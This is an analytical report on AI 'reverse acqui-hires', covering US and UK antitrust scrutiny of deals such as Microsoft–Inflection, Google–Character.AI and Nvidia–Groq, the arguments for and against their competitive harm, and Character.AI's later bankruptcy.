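In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to look closely at whether companies should have reported their acqui-hires. He ruled out a single rule for all of them but said more guidance might be needed within months. Another commissioner, Mark Meador, raised the concern that a firm might hire scarce specialists mainly to keep them from its rivals. These remarks matter politically because both men are Republicans, while the FTC opened its Inflection investigation under a Democratic chair, Lina Khan.

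On 25 March 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department formally raised the concern in a request for public comment on merger filings. They wrote that they had seen more unreported deals that in practice remove a competitor, including reverse acqui-hires that leave a startup "intact but not competitively viable". They said they were considering changes to the filing form and the HSR rules, and asked whether the current rules adequately capture such deals. The agencies' account of the problem is close to the institute's, and their question shows that they had not settled how far the existing rules reach.

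In its *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposed any change to the notification form on account of these deals. It argued that licensing does not normally reduce competition between rivals, and that hiring is very unlikely to cause harm because technology firms compete so strongly for workers. These arguments are a reason to expect many deals to pass review, but a weaker reason to think the agencies should not see the largest ones beforehand.

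The comment period closed on 26 May. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *HSR form dispute where things stand* (2026) reported only 55 comments on the public docket at the time of writing. No proposed rule on reverse acqui-hires is known to have followed. A separate court case may be slowing the agencies down. In February a federal court in Texas struck down an expanded filing form that the FTC had introduced a year earlier, because the FTC had not shown that the form's benefits reasonably outweighed its costs. The appeal is on hold until 31 December 2026 while the FTC reviews the comments. The case concerns what companies must submit rather than which deals they must report, but a rule on hiring deals could face the same test. A narrow rule would have a better chance of passing it, since few companies make deals of this kind.

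Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal have also written to ask both agencies to investigate several of these deals, including Nvidia's with Groq. According to 许's report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *规避反垄断审查？*, the senators called the deals mergers in substance. Their letter adds political pressure but does not change what the agencies must prove.

The Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured its licensing deal with Groq to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to a New York Times report of 9 September relayed in Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The department had opened the inquiry soon after the companies announced the deal in December 2025, and had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Reuters puts the price at $17 billion and other reports, such as ServerNews' *Минюст США проверит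 сделку NVIDIA с Groq, но это ничего не изменит* (2026), give $20 billion, both far above the notification threshold.

Nvidia defends the deal as an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and promoting innovation. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, points out that this does not explain why Nvidia chose the structure. Stanciuc also thinks the case will be hard to prove, because a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control of a company. That objection is stronger under EU law, where the test is whether control has changed. The HSR Act also covers asset purchases, so the Justice Department would need to show that Nvidia acquired something the Act counts as an asset, not that it controls Groq. That could be harder than with Inflection, since Groq still runs its cloud computing service.

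The inquiry had reached no conclusion by September, and according to one report, the department may find that Nvidia did nothing wrong. If it finds a violation, it could seek a fine, but it is unlikely to try to undo the deal. Canon and Toshiba's $5 million settlement was less than 0.1 per cent of the price Canon had paid. A fine on that scale would do little to discourage Nvidia, but a ruling that it should have filed would affect every later deal of this kind.

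Companies have kept using the structure despite the investigations. In August 2026, with the Groq inquiry under way, Wallstreetcn reported that Nvidia planned to pay $6 billion to license AI models from the startup Poolside, invest another $1 billion and hire more than 100 employees.

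## Do the deals harm competition?

A deal can legally count as a merger without harming competition. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger but cleared it. No other authority is known to have published a finding on whether a reverse acqui-hire in AI harmed competition, so both sides rely heavily on the CMA's decision.

### The defenders' case

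The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that later opposed changing the US notification form in response to these deals, argued in May 2024 that the Inflection deal would increase competition. Its *Comments to the UK Competition and Markets Authority* first argues that the licence was non-exclusive, so other firms could still use Inflection's models. Before the deal, outside developers could not use them at all. Inflection was now selling to businesses, so it had good reason to offer its model on as many clouds as possible.

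ITIF saw the hiring as a sign of a healthy labour market. The FTC had just announced a ban on noncompete clauses so that workers could change jobs freely, and ITIF found it ironic that another competition regulator objected when workers did so. It also expected Microsoft's new AI division to become a competitor in its own right. Microsoft was developing a large model, MAI-1, that would compete with models from Google, Meta and its partner OpenAI. ITIF warned that investors would put less money into AI if regulators limited startups' freedom to change course.

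ITIF wrote that "several" employees had moved, when almost all of them had. A company that has just lost its model builders is poorly placed to become a stronger supplier of models. MAI-1 is also weak evidence for the deal, because ITIF noted that the model reportedly used none of Inflection's work, although Mustafa Suleyman oversaw MAI-1.

Microsoft argued that Inflection was too small to matter. It told the CMA that Pi was far behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and also behind Character.AI, Anthropic's Claude and Poe. It added that new developers kept entering the market, and that teams of AI specialists had often left one company and built a strong competitor elsewhere.

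Other defenders accept that some of these deals could be harmful but see no need for new rules. *Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories*, a March 2026 article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, recommends judging them under existing merger law. A companion piece, *Acquihires and Antitrust*, goes further, arguing that transfers of talent are usually too short-lived to change a market's structure.

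### How the CMA tested for harm

The CMA looked for horizontal unilateral effects, which arise when a merger removes a rival that had constrained the buyer, allowing the buyer to raise prices, lower quality or innovate less. It did not have to show that Inflection's planned products would have succeeded. It used competition before the deal as its baseline because nobody had proposed a different one, so it did not assume that Inflection would have collapsed without the deal.

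For consumer chatbots, the CMA reused the figures on visits to 14 services' websites that it had used to establish jurisdiction. ChatGPT had 60–70% of UK visits in the month before the deal, Google's Gemini 10–20% and Character.AI 5–10%. Pi ranked tenth and was much smaller than the ninth. Its share stayed broadly flat from January to April, while many rivals' traffic grew. The CMA used the figures only as a rough guide because they left out mobile apps and Microsoft had chosen the 14 services.

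Microsoft regularly tracked other companies in its internal documents but seldom mentioned Inflection. The CMA also found no sign that Microsoft was responding to Inflection's plans. Some competing developers described Inflection as one of many, and others did not know it well enough to comment. Inflection had promoted Pi's emotional intelligence as its special strength, but several competitors said other chatbots had this too, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The CMA knew of no objective way to measure it.

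The CMA's second test concerned foundation models, the general-purpose models that chatbots and other applications run on. Inflection had only just begun to offer its model to businesses. One potential customer told the CMA that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could provide models with comparable qualities, and another saw nothing that made Inflection stand out.

The CMA accepted that Inflection had talented engineers and leaders. But it concluded that the company was not a strong innovator compared with its competitors and would probably have kept struggling to achieve its ambitions. It therefore found no grounds for an in-depth Phase 2 investigation.

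### Was Inflection a killer acquisition?

These findings go against most of the coalition's suggestion that the deal was a killer acquisition, which would require Inflection to have been a rival worth removing. Microsoft accepted that Inflection-2.5 performed comparably to many other models on standard tests, but this had not brought Inflection many users, and the CMA gave more weight to users and customers than to test results.

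Inflection's work continued after the deal. Pi was still running when the CMA decided the case, and the team had taken its plans to Microsoft. The loss of an independent developer still matters if independence itself drives innovation, and one competitor told the CMA that Inflection's independence from the large technology firms was an advantage.

The evidence on motive is less complete. Microsoft's lack of interest in Inflection before the deal makes it less likely that Microsoft planned to eliminate it, but some of Microsoft's reasons remain unpublished. The CMA also found a few references to Inflection as a potential competitor in artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) in one company's documents from late 2022 to mid-2023. The CMA withheld the company's name. The company's later documents tended to stress its differences from Inflection.

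The high price is consistent with the finding that Inflection posed little threat. A team can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Microsoft, which has the computing power and customers to use it, even if the team could not have challenged Microsoft on its own.

### What one clearance cannot show

The Phase 1 clearance is fairly strong evidence that the Inflection deal posed little threat to competition, because the CMA needed only a realistic prospect of harm to take the case further. It is much weaker evidence about other deals. In the CMA's figures, Character.AI had the third-largest share of UK visits, and Google, which hired its founders, had the second-largest. The CMA might have been more concerned about that deal under the same test, although Character.AI kept its chatbot and Google did not take over its users.

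The CMA also did not examine the combined effect of several such deals. When it cleared the Microsoft–Inflection deal on 4 September 2024, it counted Character.AI among the rivals that had constrained Inflection, although Google had hired Character.AI's founders a month earlier. If an authority judges each deal by the number of rivals left, every deal in a series can pass while the number of independent developers falls. The CMA's reasoning did not depend on Character.AI, since it also counted Google, Anthropic and Mistral, but the problem would become more serious as the number of rivals fell.

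The CMA also did not test for harm to workers or the hoarding of scarce specialists. Both of its theories of harm concerned the supply of products.

### The economic arguments

The main economic concern is the loss of a future rival. According to Truth on the Market, the evidence for killer acquisitions comes from pharmaceuticals, with much less from digital markets. *Acquihires in the Technology Sector* (Caminade, Kirk Fair et al., 2025), a review by economists at the consultancy Analysis Group, adds that a struggling startup's ideas may reach the public only with a large firm's help. It cites Android, which came from a startup of fewer than ten people that was close to shutting down when Google bought it. The example fits ordinary acquisitions better than the Inflection deal, because Microsoft did not want Inflection's product.

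According to the same review, the CMA found that Inflection had limited capacity to raise the money it needed. But in the published decision, the doubt about funding appears in Microsoft's submissions, not in the CMA's own conclusions.

A firm can hoard talent by acquiring a startup that is not a rival. In *Startup Acquisitions*, Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023) model two competing firms that could each take over a startup from an unrelated market. One firm may buy the startup mainly to keep its staff away from the other, even if it has little use for them. Caminade and colleagues explain that the effect on consumers then depends largely on what the startup would have contributed on its own and how badly its new owner uses the staff. Inflection is a poor example, because Microsoft put the team to work on Copilot. The theory may fit other deals better, but a regulator would need evidence of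 what the staff did after they moved.

Defenders of the deals reply that employees can leave. According to the studies that Caminade and colleagues review, employees who arrive through an acquisition leave at much higher rates than other workers, and the most senior and educated are the most likely to go. These departures make it difficult to hoard talent permanently, but they do less to make up for the loss of a rival, because an engineer who leaves Microsoft two years later does not restore Inflection to what it was in 2024.

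The effect on wages is harder to predict. Caminade and colleagues describe a model in which people accept lower pay at a startup because they value its culture or mission. A firm that recruits them individually must compensate them for giving this up, but it may not have to if it buys the whole startup, especially if the staff have few other options. In a reverse acqui-hire the staff still receive individual offers, which gives them some protection, but if they decline, the startup they stay at may be about to lose its leaders. Leading AI specialists also have many potential employers, so the wage argument is probably weaker for them than for colleagues whose skills are in less demand.

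At a panel reported in Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets*, a speaker named Quillian said that challenging mass hiring could put the US Federal Trade Commission in an "awkward position" because the agency also wants workers to be free to change jobs.

There is evidence on both sides about whether restricting reverse acqui-hires would reduce investment in startups, but no one has clearly measured the effect. Venture capitalists fund startups partly because they hope to sell them. Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, cited by Caminade and colleagues, argue that reverse acqui-hires arose because merger scrutiny had made ordinary sales harder. Restricting these deals too could reduce funding. But they reward investors less dependably than sales do. Inflection's investors made a modest profit, while investors in Prompt AI reportedly did not recover all their money after a similar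 deal with Apple.

FTC commissioner Mark Meador is more concerned about which startups get funded. MLex (2026) reported that Meador said in March 2026 that investors will favour ideas that appeal to a dominant firm if selling to that firm is the likeliest and most lucrative outcome. There could still be plenty of startups, but fewer that try to displace the incumbents. If Meador is right, total investment is a poor measure of whether the deals are harmless.

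### Kazimirov's comparison of three deals

In *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions*, a working paper for the American Antitrust Institute, Kazimirov (2025) compares the Inflection, Character.AI and Adept deals and asks whether each large firm mainly wanted to use the startup's talent or to stop the startup from becoming a competitor. Kazimirov looks for clues in the type of licence, any premium paid to investors, how closely the companies' products competed and whether the startup abandoned a product. Kazimirov then considers whether the large firm's later innovation made up for the loss.

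| | Inflection (Microsoft) | Character.AI (Google) | Adept (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding raised | More than $1 billion | $193 million | More than $400 million |
| Business before the deal | Own models and a chatbot | Own models and chatbots | Own models, no public product |
| Payment to investors | 1.1 to 1.5 times their investment | About 2.5 times the 2023 share price | Not public |
| Business after the deal | AI for business customers | Chatbots using open-source models | AI agents for specific tasks |
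| Kazimirov's ranking of risk | Middle | Highest | Lowest |

All three licences were non-exclusive, so they are of little help in judging harm to competition. Kazimirov gives more weight to the startups' decisions to stop trying to match the leading model developers. Google's deal ranks highest because Google already competed with Character.AI and paid a modest premium. Amazon's ranks lowest because, in Kazimirov's account, Amazon had not yet released a foundation model. But Amazon had offered its own Titan models since 2023, which weakens that distinction.

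Kazimirov acknowledges that these clues are uncertain. A high price could mean that Google feared Character.AI, or that Character.AI had a popular product. A startup may abandon its models because it has lost its engineers, or because competing had already become too expensive. To measure the harm, an agency would have to know how well the startup would have done without the deal, and Kazimirov accepts that nobody can know this with confidence. The ranking can help an agency decide which deal to investigate first, but it does not show that any of the three was harmful.

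### What happened next

Inflection announced a new management team in May 2024 and a cap on message volume that August. The CMA's account ends there, and no authority is known to have checked since whether Inflection became the serious supplier to businesses that ITIF expected. Its competitive importance in 2026 is therefore unclear.

How much the former Inflection team added to Microsoft's own models is unclear. Kazimirov credits the hiring with helping Microsoft enter the market and mentions Phi-4, a small model released in December 2024. But the CMA says Microsoft was developing small and large language models before the deal.

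After the Google deal, Character.AI stopped developing its own models. It filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026) and put its business up for sale.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a newly formed company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, initially bid $10 million, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. It won the auction with an offer of more than $32 million for the app, brand and AI models, Character.AI announced on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The offer includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for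 a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology and for certain legal claims. The court had yet to hold its December hearing on the sale, and 42 state attorneys general had objected because the data for sale includes children's conversations.

The winning bid is a little over 1% of the $2.5 billion at which the Google deal valued Character.AI. This fall in value is consistent with Open Markets' warning that these deals can leave a startup unable to compete, but it does not show that the Google deal caused the bankruptcy. Harrison Dupré later reported in Futurism (2026) that Character.AI had always struggled to make a profit, and that its bankruptcy papers showed large legal fees and running costs that exceeded its income.

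Several families sued Character.AI over harm to children. One suit came from the mother of a 14-year-old user who died by suicide in February 2024, about six months before the Google deal. The company settled those cases in 2026. Losing its founders and researchers may have made these problems harder to solve, but there is no direct evidence of how much harder.
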